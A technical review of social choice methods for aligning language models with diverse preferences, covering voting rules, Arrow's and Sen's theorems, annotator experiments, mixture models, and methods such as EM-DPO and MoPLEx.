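In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) represents individual people instead of groups and has their reward models vote whenever the language model answers. Most other work on social choice in alignment combines preferences before deployment, as *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* notes.

The method uses a few basic reward functions shared by the population. Each participant's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so a new participant adds only a short list of weights, which developers can estimate from a small number of comparisons. To answer a prompt, the language model writes several varied candidates, each reward model in a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers recruit new participants and retire old jurors without retraining the basic functions.

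Freedman compared four voting rules on simulated juries: plurality, which counts only first places, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland. The jurors represented people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and Freedman set their values by hand along six moral dimensions such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 chose among answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman redrew each jury 200 times. The four rules usually elected the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from the same century, but for only one of three questions when the jury mixed centuries.

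On the other two questions, gender equality and marriage, the rules split the same way. Plurality and instant runoff elected the answer the 16th-century jury had chosen, while Borda and Copeland elected the 20th-century jury's choice. This is likely because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, so they ranked the same answer first. Borda and Copeland also counted the lower places on everyone's ballots, where the 20th-century answer did better.

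Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more for diverse juries, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin because it comes from only three questions and invented values. The 20th-century juries were also almost as divided as the mixed ones, yet all four rules agreed on every question for them.

With a jury, an auditor can see how each juror ranked the candidates and test what another rule would have chosen. But each vote still produces one winner, so a permanent majority on the jury can win every time.

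### When one policy must serve everyone

Some decisions and answers have to be the same for everyone. An organ exchange cannot run a different allocation system for each moral outlook, and a factual question has the same correct answer for every group. Halpern and colleagues also accept that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a calibrated mix of opinions.

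In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) had already studied how to share influence over one common policy. In their setting, a system repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and each person has a different reward function over the outcomes. People could in theory rank all the possible policies and vote, but there are far too many to list.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt Borda scoring by measuring volume instead of counting policies. They represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The points form a many-dimensional solid, and a person's Borda score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume that the person ranks below it. Approval voting can use the same measure. For example, a person might approve any policy they rank above 90% of the volume. Doubling someone's rewards changes neither result,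 but could change the outcome if developers added up everyone's rewards.

The same idea can be used to define several kinds of fairness. Suppose 60% of people rank policies in exactly the opposite order from the other 40%. If the majority ranks a fraction F of all policies below the chosen one, the minority ranks 1 − F below it.

- Borda's rule maximises 0.6F + 0.4(1 − F), so it sets F to 1 and gives the majority everything.
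- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest individual score as high as possible, so it sets F to 0.5. It would do the same if the minority were only 1% of the population.
- The proportional veto core lets any x% of people rule out x% of the policies, which leaves an F of about 0.6.

The veto core therefore gives a proportional result even though one policy applies to everyone. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives.

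They compared several of the rules in a simulation in which a system could inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximising total reward almost ignored one of the five people and produced a Gini index, a measure of inequality, of 0.44. The index was 0.08 for 90% approval and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile, which spread benefits almost evenly. Borda did well here because no group had a permanent majority.

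Finding the winning policy can be computationally hard even in a setting like the simulation, which had only 243 possible states and known reward functions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get close to the best plurality score in every case, and Alamdari and colleagues had to use integer programming for approval and Borda voting. A language model has far more possible policies, so these rules are useful mainly as definitions of fairness until someone can approximate them at that scale.

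### Missing labels and narrower views

GLHF depends on group labels in training and in use. Developers may not know a user's age or politics, and users may have good reasons not to tell them. Labels are also crude. Halpern and colleagues point out that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of people's disagreement, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still differ sharply. Finer groups describe people better but leave less data for each group. Calibrated ensembles and the proportional method avoid labels, but developers using them do not know which answer suits which user.

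Better information about users creates a different problem. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they report calls to limit it. A user whose politics the model has inferred might never see the best case for the other side, even though each answer would score well by that user's own preferences. Pairwise calibration uses small ensembles partly for this reason. A handful of policies can represent broad differences of outlook without fitting each person's views exactly.

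Showing several answers at once avoids both problems, because it needs no labels and lets the user see other views. Cai and Zheng's multi-player game trains a model to do this. They note, however, that a company could use a small additional model to predict which answer a user would choose. If the company then showed only that answer, it would need personal data again, and the user would no longer see the alternatives.

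## The case that no voting rule is enough

The methods described so far differ in how they combine people's judgements, but they all assume that developers should combine them and can do it well. Some sceptics cite theorems showing that every voting rule has a serious flaw. Others argue that preferences are the wrong thing to count, or that earlier decisions, such as who gets a vote, matter more than the rule.

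### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known of these theorems in 1951, and Maskin wanted to weaken its independence condition. Four of the theorem's five conditions also appear in Maskin's argument: the rule must work for every possible set of rankings (universal domain), respect unanimous preferences (the weak Pareto principle), satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and have no dictator whose preferences always prevail. The fifth, ordering, requires the collective preference to cover every pair of options and contain no cycles.

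Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions. Independence requires the rule to settle each pair of responses using only the votes on that pair. In the special case where the rule also meets the conditions of May's theorem, it must decide each pair by majority vote. But majority votes can form a Condorcet cycle, which violates the ordering condition. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat annotators unequally, so giving some of them extra votes does not help unless one ends up deciding everything.

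Pairwise majority voting fails only the ordering condition. Kemeny's rule returns a ranking but violates independence, as Borda's and Copeland's rules do.

### Sen's theorem and Mishra's argument

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. He concluded that no voting rule lets a group of annotators train a model while respecting democratic norms, even if the annotators represent the users perfectly.

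His argument also relies on a theorem about individual rights that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen illustrated it with two people, Lewd and Prude, and a controversial novel. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. If each has the right to decide about his own reading, "Lewd reads" should rank above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and respecting this unanimous preference completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such cycles if it respects unanimity and gives at least two people a private choice of this kind.

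Mishra infers that RLHF cannot democratically produce a model that respects every user's private preferences, such as a student's wish to avoid language they consider racist. But his own example does not contain the conflict. One annotator ranks three statements about a political party "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". The second annotator's ranking satisfies both rights that Mishra assigns and the only unanimous preference.

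Sen's theorem also supports a weaker conclusion than Mishra's. If Lewd and Prude each decide for themselves, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. Both would rather swap, but only because each wants to control what the other reads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response to the theorem is to override some unanimous preferences to protect rights, and another is to ignore preferences that meddle in other people's private affairs. Developers can therefore let each student choose a language setting, but they will sometimes have to ignore a unanimous wish about somebody else's setting.

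Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes the model, and ideally agree on a common rule. This would be useful even without Arrow's theorem, because different rules can produce different models from the same rankings. He also recommends aligning models with particular groups. This reduces disagreement, but the theorem still applies to any group of two or more people choosing among at least three options.

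### Why an imperfect rule can still be better

Arrow's theorem does not measure how often a rule violates a condition or how much harm results. Borda's and Copeland's rules both violate independence, for example, but when there is a Condorcet winner, removing losing responses never changes the winner under Copeland's rule. Someone who cares about independence therefore has a reason to prefer Copeland's rule to Borda's.

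Conitzer and colleagues conclude that rules based on rankings have to relax independence, which still leaves many methods, including Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that worst-case theorems can exclude methods that would work well on realistic data, though the review also warns that good average performance may not hold if the data changes.

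People's preferences may also be more orderly than the theorem assumes. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied options that can be arranged along a line, such as answers ordered by length. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose 35 annotators prefer a short answer, 25 a medium one and 40 a long one, and nobody ranks the medium answer last. The medium answer beats the short one by 65 to 35 and the long one by 60 to 40, although the fewest annotators rank it first. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

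Evidence from opinion polls in which participants deliberate together is consistent with discussion making preferences more single-peaked. But annotators usually work alone, and the responses they compare can differ in length, tone, accuracy and politics at once, so placing the responses along a single line will often describe the annotators' preferences poorly.

Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings contain too little information. If every annotator's utilities were on a common scale, developers could add them up. The totals for a and b would not depend on c, and they would always produce a ranking. Finding that scale is difficult, and Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities had no meaning.

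The theorems are a strong argument against calling any voting rule neutral or uniquely democratic, but they give only weak grounds for rejecting a better rule.

### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a deeper objection, arguing that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others.

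One of their targets is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system respects unanimous preferences. Its utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the starting point because people may find two options impossible to compare, and their preferences change with experience and circumstances. Preferences also come from values and reasons, so a system that only satisfies preferences may miss what people care about. Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine how much weight each person gets. To make the weights equal, Harsanyi needed a separate argument about what people would choose if they did not know who they would be.

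The objection is especially strong for RLHF because annotators often judge how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than report what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements and treat them as evidence about a standard. If most annotators fail to notice a certain form of discrimination, a majority vote gives the wrong answer about harm, even if it represents the annotators accurately.

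The right aggregation method then depends on the question. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That doesn't settle whether the model should generate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harm, developers might select annotators from the people most at risk, or give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

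*Positive Alignment* (2026) develops the same approach. A model that works as a tutor should meet the professional ethics of teaching, and one that mediates disputes should be impartial. Preferences remain informative, but the people affected should set the standards through fair deliberation.

### What a vote can still do

People disagree about norms too, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can probably agree on norms much more easily than on a scale for ranking all outcomes. Where people have not agreed, developers could use norms that those people would hypothetically accept. Each group could also run its own system if that system has little effect on outsiders.

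These replies leave much undecided. Two developers may reach different conclusions about what people would accept, and requiring actual agreement lets anyone who benefits from the current arrangement block a change. In the hardest cases, where systems seriously affect outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

A voting rule can help people choose between proposed principles. A short list of principles is easier to read and discuss than thousands of pairs of responses, and the public can criticize the result. People may still have to choose between conflicting principles, and a majority could adopt one that harms a minority, so a veto or a list of protected rights might be necessary.

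Voting can also help people apply a principle they have already accepted. Two annotators may agree that a model should avoid harm but disagree about whether a particular response is harmful. Pooling their judgements makes sense under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, and developers could reasonably give more weight to people who know more about that harm.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as voters. Annotators would explain their rankings by rating how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The model would learn to rate responses on each principle and then combine the ratings. This makes the reasons for a decision easier to inspect, but Arrow's problem returns if each principle yields only a ranking. If three responses rank a > b > c on helpfulness, b > c > a on honesty and c > a > b on harmlessness, the rankings produce a Condorcet cycle,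 just as people's rankings can.

### Who votes, and how much each vote counts

Suppose two groups of annotators rank all responses in opposite orders. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules and maximal lotteries all select the larger group's favourite. If that group's share falls from 60% to 40%, all four switch to the other group's favourite. In this case the choice between the rules makes no difference, and the developers decide the outcome by how they recruit and weight the annotators.

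Recruitment of annotators often depends on cost. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour is cheaper in those countries. Even if their judgements are careful and fair, a voting rule cannot add the views of people who were not asked.

Even with a representative sample, it may be reasonable to give some people's votes more weight than others'. To maximise total utility in a choice between two options, a voting rule should weight each person's vote in proportion to what that person has at stake. In the college admissions example, 80 of 100 customers are well off and would prefer the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant less. If the advice matters five times as much to each of the other 20, the weighted vote is 100 to 80 in favour of mentioning it. A wrong estimate of the stakes can produce the wrong result, and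 whoever makes the estimate has great influence.

### An experiment on annotators and methods

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much several of these decisions affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

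The groups' ratings differed. In the extended version of the study (2025), men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness on scales from 0 to 1. In a check of 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

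| What varied | Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 less toxicity |
| Politics | Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | 0.049 more emotional awareness |
| Ethnicity | White people's ratings instead of Black people's | 0.046 more emotional awareness |
| Rating scale | Five points instead of two | 0.044 less toxicity |
| Disagreement | Every rating instead of the most common one | 0.084 less toxicity |
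| Disagreement | Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 less toxicity |
| Training method | DPO instead of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 less toxicity |

These results count against the claim that the electorate matters more than the method. The treatment of disagreement affected toxicity more than the choice between women's and men's ratings did. One likely reason is that members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement within the groups on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

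The size of the dataset explains some of the differences. Keeping only unanimous ratings leaves few examples, which may be why this method reduced toxicity by only 0.039 compared with an untrained model, while keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242. Dataset size is a less convincing explanation for the weak result of the majority method, which keeps the most common rating for each response. That method reduced toxicity by 0.158, while averaging, which also leaves one rating per response, reduced it by 0.229. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no single most common rating, and Ali and colleagues then chose at random. Picking one person's rating at random in every case gave a similar reduction, 0.146.

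The experiment did not compare Borda's rule with Copeland's. Its "majority vote" chose the most common rating of a single response, whereas Copeland's rule compares responses head to head. The researchers also created the two-point scale by converting five-point ratings, so they did not test how people would have answered a simpler question. All seven models were small (14 billion parameters or fewer) and had few or no safety restrictions.

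Lower toxicity is a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that a model represents its annotators better. If many of them preferred rougher answers, the less toxic model might represent them worse. The comparison depends on a measure of success that the researchers chose in advance, which supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument that counting preferences cannot replace deciding what the system should do.

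### The questions before the vote

Everyone rated responses from the same set, so the experiment did not test how much the choice of prompts and responses matters. To include a range of views, Ali and colleagues told the model that wrote the responses to answer from different perspectives, such as that of a Republican voter or an empathetic person. Without such variety, annotators might have to choose between several versions of the same opinion.

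Conitzer and colleagues leave a series of such questions open:

- **What are people choosing between?** The options could be single responses, probabilities of giving different responses, or complete models. Nobody can sensibly rank all the possible settings of a neural network. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing models by their impacts instead.
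- **Who gives feedback?** Developers could select a representative sample, as some citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Small children and animals would need somebody to represent them.
- **What form should feedback take?** It should be natural to give, informative and usable in training. Written comments meet the first two requirements, but developers may find them hard to use.
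- **Should every vote count equally?** Some annotators have more experience, and others may have been influenced by each other, so their answers are not independent.
- **Which properties of a rule matter most?** Resistance to near-duplicates may matter more for chatbots than for elections, and dishonest answers are a risk in both.
- **Should developers correct for human psychology?** People can become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as in decisions about kidney allocation. But developers could misuse "corrections" to remove inconvenient opinions.
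- **Should there be one system or several?** Separate systems can serve different groups, but they may come into conflict if they pursue different goals.

Social choice theory can help with some of these questions, including how to select an assembly and how to elicit preferences. But somebody still has to make an initial decision, because even a vote on who should take part requires a list of voters.

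## How the rules differ when votes come from a mixture of groups

For a given set of annotators and responses, how much the voting rule matters depends on why the annotators disagree. If they are all judging the same thing but some groups are better at it than others, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule tend towards the same ranking as votes accumulate. If the groups want different things, the two rules can produce different rankings however many votes the developers collect.

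### One central ranking

Theorists describe the first case with a mixture model in which all groups share a central ranking and differ only in how noisily they report it. The simplest version builds on a model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It measures the distance d between two rankings by counting the pairs that they put in opposite orders. An annotator reports a ranking with probability proportional to

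φ^d

where d is the ranking's distance from the central one and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures noise. When φ is near 0, annotators almost always report the central ranking, and when it is 1, all rankings are equally likely. With three responses and φ = 0.5, an annotator reports the central ranking 38% of the time and its exact reverse 5% of the time.

Suppose a comes directly above b in the central ranking. Swapping them in any ballot changes d by exactly 1, so a ballot with a above b is 1/φ times as likely as its swapped twin. An annotator therefore orders the pair correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), and for a mixture of groups with vote shares w_g,

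P(a over b) = Σ w_g / (1 + φ_g)

This is above 1/2 as long as at least one group does better than random guessing. Responses further apart are even easier to order. With enough annotators, the pairwise majorities therefore reproduce the central ranking, and so does Copeland's rule. Borda's rule gives the same ranking, because the higher of two responses beats the lower one and does at least as well against every other response, so its average is higher.

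The same argument works for a Plackett-Luce mixture with a shared centre, in which each group has its own utilities and its own β but all groups put the responses in the same order. This version is more flexible because it can represent a group that might easily recognise the best response but confuse the remaining responses with one another, which a single φ cannot represent.

Differences in skill still affect how many annotators developers need. Suppose all annotators have φ = 0.9, so that they order neighbouring responses correctly 53% of the time. Developers then need about 970 annotators for a 95% chance that the majority orders such a pair correctly. If experts with φ = 0.1 replace a tenth of the annotators, average accuracy rises to 56% and about 160 annotators are enough.

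Developers may also be able to identify which voters are experts. In *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings*, Collas and Irurozki (2021) studied a mixture of two Mallows groups with the same centre. Their method calculates each ranking's average distance from all the others, which is smaller for experts because their rankings cluster around the centre. The proof that this separates the groups requires non-experts to be, on average, more than twice as far from the central ranking as experts. Suppose there are ten items, a fifth of the voters are experts, and the average distance from the centre is 5 for experts and 20 for the rest. The bound then guarantees a correct separation with 95% probability from about 3,700 rankings.

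Two rules that both recover the truth with enough data may need different amounts of it. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 voters who each ranked ten of 100 items. Kemeny's rule was the most accurate under Mallows noise, and a fitted Plackett-Luce model was the most accurate under Plackett-Luce noise. In each case, this is the rule statisticians would derive from the noise model. The same rules also gave the most similar rankings across random halves of the voters.

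Votes from real evaluators fit the Mallows pattern less well. In two rounds of proposal reviews for the ALMA radio telescope, each with more than 1,600 reviewers, Borda's rule and the Plackett-Luce model were about equally stable, and Kemeny's rule was clearly less stable. Kemeny's rule may have done worse partly because Berker and colleagues stopped each computer search for the Kemeny ranking after 15 minutes.

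### The surprisingly popular answer

If experts are rare, developers can use the "surprisingly popular" method, which asks each annotator for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It selects the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted. Suppose 30% of participants say that country X has more inhabitants than country Y, and 70% say the opposite. The 30% know that theirs is a minority view and predict 30% support for it. The others expect nearly everyone to agree with them and predict 9% support for X. The average prediction for X is about 15%, but X got 30%, so the method selects X.

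Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, compared a version of surprisingly popular voting for rankings with Copeland's rule. They fitted mixtures with a shared centre to data from 432 participants, who had ranked sets of five countries by population, films by box-office earnings or paintings by auction price. They found that three groups (experts, intermediates and non-experts) explained the data better than two. They then simulated 500 votes from three-group mixtures in which only 1% of voters, about five people, were experts. As the number of votes grew, surprisingly popular voting came closer to the true ranking than Copeland's rule did, and its results varied less. It also did better on a sample of 48 real responses.

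Copeland's rule had less information in this comparison because it used only the votes, not the predictions. The simulations also assumed a shared centre, so the majority on each pair would eventually have been right anyway, and the method only reached the right answer sooner. The method is more useful when most people share a misconception, as in the example of the two countries. A mixture with one centre cannot represent that situation, because the non-experts' votes are then centred on a different, wrong ranking.

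Annotators' predictions of each other's answers help little when the conflict is over values. If 40% of annotators favour a political answer and everyone expected 30%, the difference shows that people misjudged each other's opinions, but it is no evidence that the 40% are right.

### Two groups that want different things

When the groups have different central rankings, there is no single true ranking to recover, and the rules can select different responses even with unlimited data. The following example has three responses and two groups, whose members answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 20.

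| | Share of votes | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Members of group 1 prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−20 × 0.2)), or 98%, and members of group 2 almost never do. Across both groups, A is preferred to B with probability 0.6 × 0.98, or 59%. A also beats C 60% of the time, so A is the Condorcet winner and Copeland's rule selects it. B beats C almost 100% of the time. The Borda scores are (0.59 + 0.60)/2, or 0.59, for A and (0.41 + 1.00)/2, or 0.71, for B, so Borda's rule selects B.

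B has much higher utilitarian welfare than A, 0.88 to 0.60. Group 1 would lose only 0.2 if B were chosen over A, and group 2 would gain 1. Borda's rule reaches the better result here because group 2 ranks C between B and A, which counts under the rule as a sign of a strong preference for B over A.

If group 1's utility for B drops from 0.8 to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, group 1 still ranks the responses A, B, C, and group 2 still ranks them B, C, A. Copeland's rule still selects A, and Borda's rule still selects B, by 0.66 to 0.60. But the average utility of B is now 0.46, against 0.60 for A, so this time Copeland's rule makes the better choice.

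If the annotators made no errors, each group would report the same ranking in both versions, and every pairwise percentage would be identical. No rule that uses only those votes could then select the better response in both.

Noise changes this because, in the Bradley-Terry model, people make more errors when they care less about the difference between two options. The table shows the effect of lowering β from 20 to 5.

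| Group 1's utility for B | β | Prefer A to B | Copeland selects | Borda selects | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 59% | A | B | B |
| 0.8 | 5 | 44% | B | B | B |
| 0.1 | 20 | 60% | A | B | A |
| 0.1 | 5 | 60% | A | A | A |

In the first version with β = 5, members of group 1 only slightly prefer A to B, so they choose B 27% of the time. Members of group 2 strongly prefer B and choose A less than 1% of the time. A therefore loses its majority. To keep it, A needs at least five in six of group 1's votes, which requires a β of about 8. In the second version, Borda's rule switches to A once β reaches about 8. When β is lower and answers are noisier, both rules select the response with the higher welfare in both versions.

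This benefit depends on the kind of noise. Suppose the annotators made no errors of judgement but clicked at random for a fifth of their answers, whatever the question. Then 58% of the votes would favour A over B in both versions, and the errors would carry no information about how much anybody cared. Noisy answers also require more annotators because they narrow the majorities. A developer therefore can't improve welfare simply by recruiting careless people.

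Oko and colleagues' defence of RLHF, described earlier, relies on the same link between errors and intensity. That link is an empirical assumption about annotators, which voting theory can't establish.

### How often the rules disagree

One example cannot show how often two rules differ. For three responses, the shares of people who hold each of the six possible rankings fully describe a population. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* reports a simulation in which all splits among these rankings were equally likely. About 6% of the splits produced a Condorcet cycle.

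An exact calculation over the same splits shows that 1/16 of them (6.25%) produce a cycle. Another 1/12 (8.3%) have a Condorcet winner that Borda's rule does not select. Borda's rule selects the Condorcet winner in the remaining 85% or so.

Small panels behave differently. If five annotators rank three responses at random, their ballots can combine in 7,776 ways. Of these combinations, 540 (6.9%) contain a cycle, but Borda's rule puts another response strictly ahead of a Condorcet winner in only 60 (0.8%). All 60 have the same pattern as the ballots of the five people who ranked three colours in the first section.

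Cycles become much more common as the list of responses grows. Suppose three annotators rank 300 responses at random. Any given set of three responses forms a cycle with probability 12/216, or 1 in 18. Now divide the list into 100 separate sets of three. The chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. The paper proves a general result of this kind for three or more annotators: with n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

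1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For random rankings, the same constants work for any number of annotators. The paper extends the result to the Plackett-Luce model with utilities in a limited range, but there the constants depend on the number of annotators.

Many of these cycles can come from small panels rather than from lasting disagreement, as can the rarity of Condorcet winners discussed under maximal lotteries. If everybody has the same utilities, with a better than b by 0.1 and β at 5, most members of a three-person panel vote for b in 32% of cases, compared with fewer than 1% for a panel of 101. The theorem therefore shows that datasets with few votes per pair will contain cycles, but not that the population's own preferences are cyclic. The paper also cites Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) for cyclic preferences in real data.

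If voters form two groups of different sizes, and the members of each group agree among themselves and make no errors, the larger group wins every comparison and no cycle can occur. Borda's rule can still select a response other than the larger group's favourite. With three responses and a 60–40 split, it does so for only one of the smaller group's six possible rankings, the one that puts the larger group's second choice first and that group's favourite last, as in the example above. With four responses and the same split, it does so for six of the 24 possible rankings and produces a tie for one more.

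A longer list of responses also lets a smaller minority overturn the result under Borda. Suppose the larger group ranks A first and B second, while the smaller group ranks B first and A last. With m responses, B wins if the smaller group has more than 1/m of the votes, which is just over 10% for ten responses. The choice between Borda and Copeland is therefore likely to matter more when developers sample many responses per prompt than it does in three-candidate examples.

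None of these calculations uses real annotators' preferences. In Freedman's simulated juries, the rules disagreed more often when jurors came from different centuries, but the jurors' values were also invented.

Berker and colleagues used real votes from 25 US city elections, with 4 to 25 candidates each, to test how much each rule's ranking depends on which voters happen to take part. They repeatedly split the voters into random halves and compared the rankings each rule produced for the two halves. In 21 of the elections, at least one rule always gave identical rankings, but it was not always the same rule. Instant runoff, which all these cities used, was sometimes the least stable of the rules tested. Two perfectly stable rules could still elect different candidates.

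### Why one comparison per person hides the groups

The worked example gave the groups' utilities in advance, but developers see only annotators' answers and would have to infer the groups from them. Halpern and colleagues explain why this is impossible when each annotator makes a single comparison. Suppose response a has a utility of 2 for everybody, and response b has a utility of 3 for half the population and 1 for the other half. The pooled vote is 50–50, as it would be if b also had a utility of 2 for everybody and people chose at random.

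Both responses have an average utility of 2, so a utilitarian would not mind the confusion, but it matters to anyone who wants to treat the groups evenly. One such standard, Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities. For one member of each group, the product is 4 for a and 3 for b, so a is better by this standard, but one comparison per person can't show that.

Asking each person the same question twice can help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. With β = 2, members of each group choose their preferred response 88% of the time. If developers could get two independent answers from each person, the answers would match 79% of the time, compared with 50% in an indifferent population. The second answer lets developers estimate how much the probability of choosing a varies between people, whereas a single answer gives only the average.

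With two groups, each pair has three unknowns: the size of the first group and each group's probability of choosing option a. Without further assumptions, developers would need three independent answers from each person to work these out. The results that Halpern and colleagues review require only two, because they assume that preferences follow a common structure across responses, such as each person giving fixed weights to a few known features. Answers to different comparisons then reflect the same underlying taste, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

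Other kinds of feedback can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to pick the best of three responses identifies preferences almost completely under suitable conditions. Response time also contains information about the strength of a preference, but datasets that record only the choice omit it.

Disagreement in the data may come from the form of the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split votes reflect lasting differences between people, answers that a forced choice hides, or both. An annotator who thinks two responses are equally good, or who rejects both, still has to pick one. The resulting votes can look like a conflict between groups when the annotators just had no way to answer "both" or "neither".

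*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda scores when annotators differ, even though it skips the reward model.

### What a longer ranking adds

One person's ranking of several responses contains several comparisons, but it has to be long enough. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and two equal-sized groups.

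| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second population | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In the first population, the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. If each annotator ranks only three of the four responses, the two populations produce exactly the same data, because no annotator reports an opinion on both pairs. A ranking of all four shows which preferences go together.

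Li and colleagues adapt a theorem from Zhao and co-authors (2016) to show that if the population is a mixture of k Plackett-Luce groups, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses are not enough to identify the groups in general. Identifying two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying three requires at least six.

The theorem is consistent with the finding that two comparisons per person can be enough, because the two results rely on different data and assumptions. A person who compares A with B and then C with D gives an opinion on four responses, which a ranking of three cannot provide. The positive results also assume a structure that connects the responses, while the theorem allows every group to have any utilities. In practice, a neural network imposes some structure because it applies what it learns about one prompt to others, but how much this helps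 is an empirical question.

### EM-DPO and MoPLEx

Methods that try to learn unlabelled groups usually rely on an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM). EM-DPO, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, combines it with DPO. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this approach, it infers the hidden types of annotators and trains a policy for each type at the same time. The general procedure has four steps:

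1. Start with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed group, and give the groups equal shares.
2. For each annotator's answers, calculate how likely each copy makes them, and from that the probability that the annotator belongs to each group.
3. Retrain every copy on all the data, giving more weight to the answers that probably came from its group, and update the groups' shares.
4. Repeat until the results settle down.

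If the first group's copy of the model gives an annotator's ranking a probability of 0.3, the second group's copy gives it 0.1, and the groups are equally large, the annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. With only one comparison per person, many different sets of groups fit the data equally well, and the algorithm will settle on one of them. The EM-DPO paper therefore argues for collecting richer feedback than pairwise comparisons.

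MoPLEx applies the same procedure to whole rankings. Many datasets contain only short rankings, so Li and colleagues lengthen them with extra responses from the base model, which they place below the ones annotators ranked. In a check with trained ranking models, more than 81% of the added responses scored lower than the existing ones. To save computing time, MoPLEx scores only a few responses exactly and estimates the rest.

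Li and colleagues tested the method with a small model, Qwen-3-0.6B, on two datasets. UltraFeedback ranks four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and they treated each criterion as a group. They also used 12 demographic profiles from Persona, which contains pairwise comparisons. The table shows how often each method assigned a ranking to the right group and how often it ordered a pair of responses correctly.

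| Method | Right group, UltraFeedback | Right group, Persona | Right order, UltraFeedback | Right order, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (one model) | – | – | 58% | 58% |
| LiPO (one model) | – | – | 63% | 57% |
| EM-DPO | 27% | 18% | 59% | 50% |
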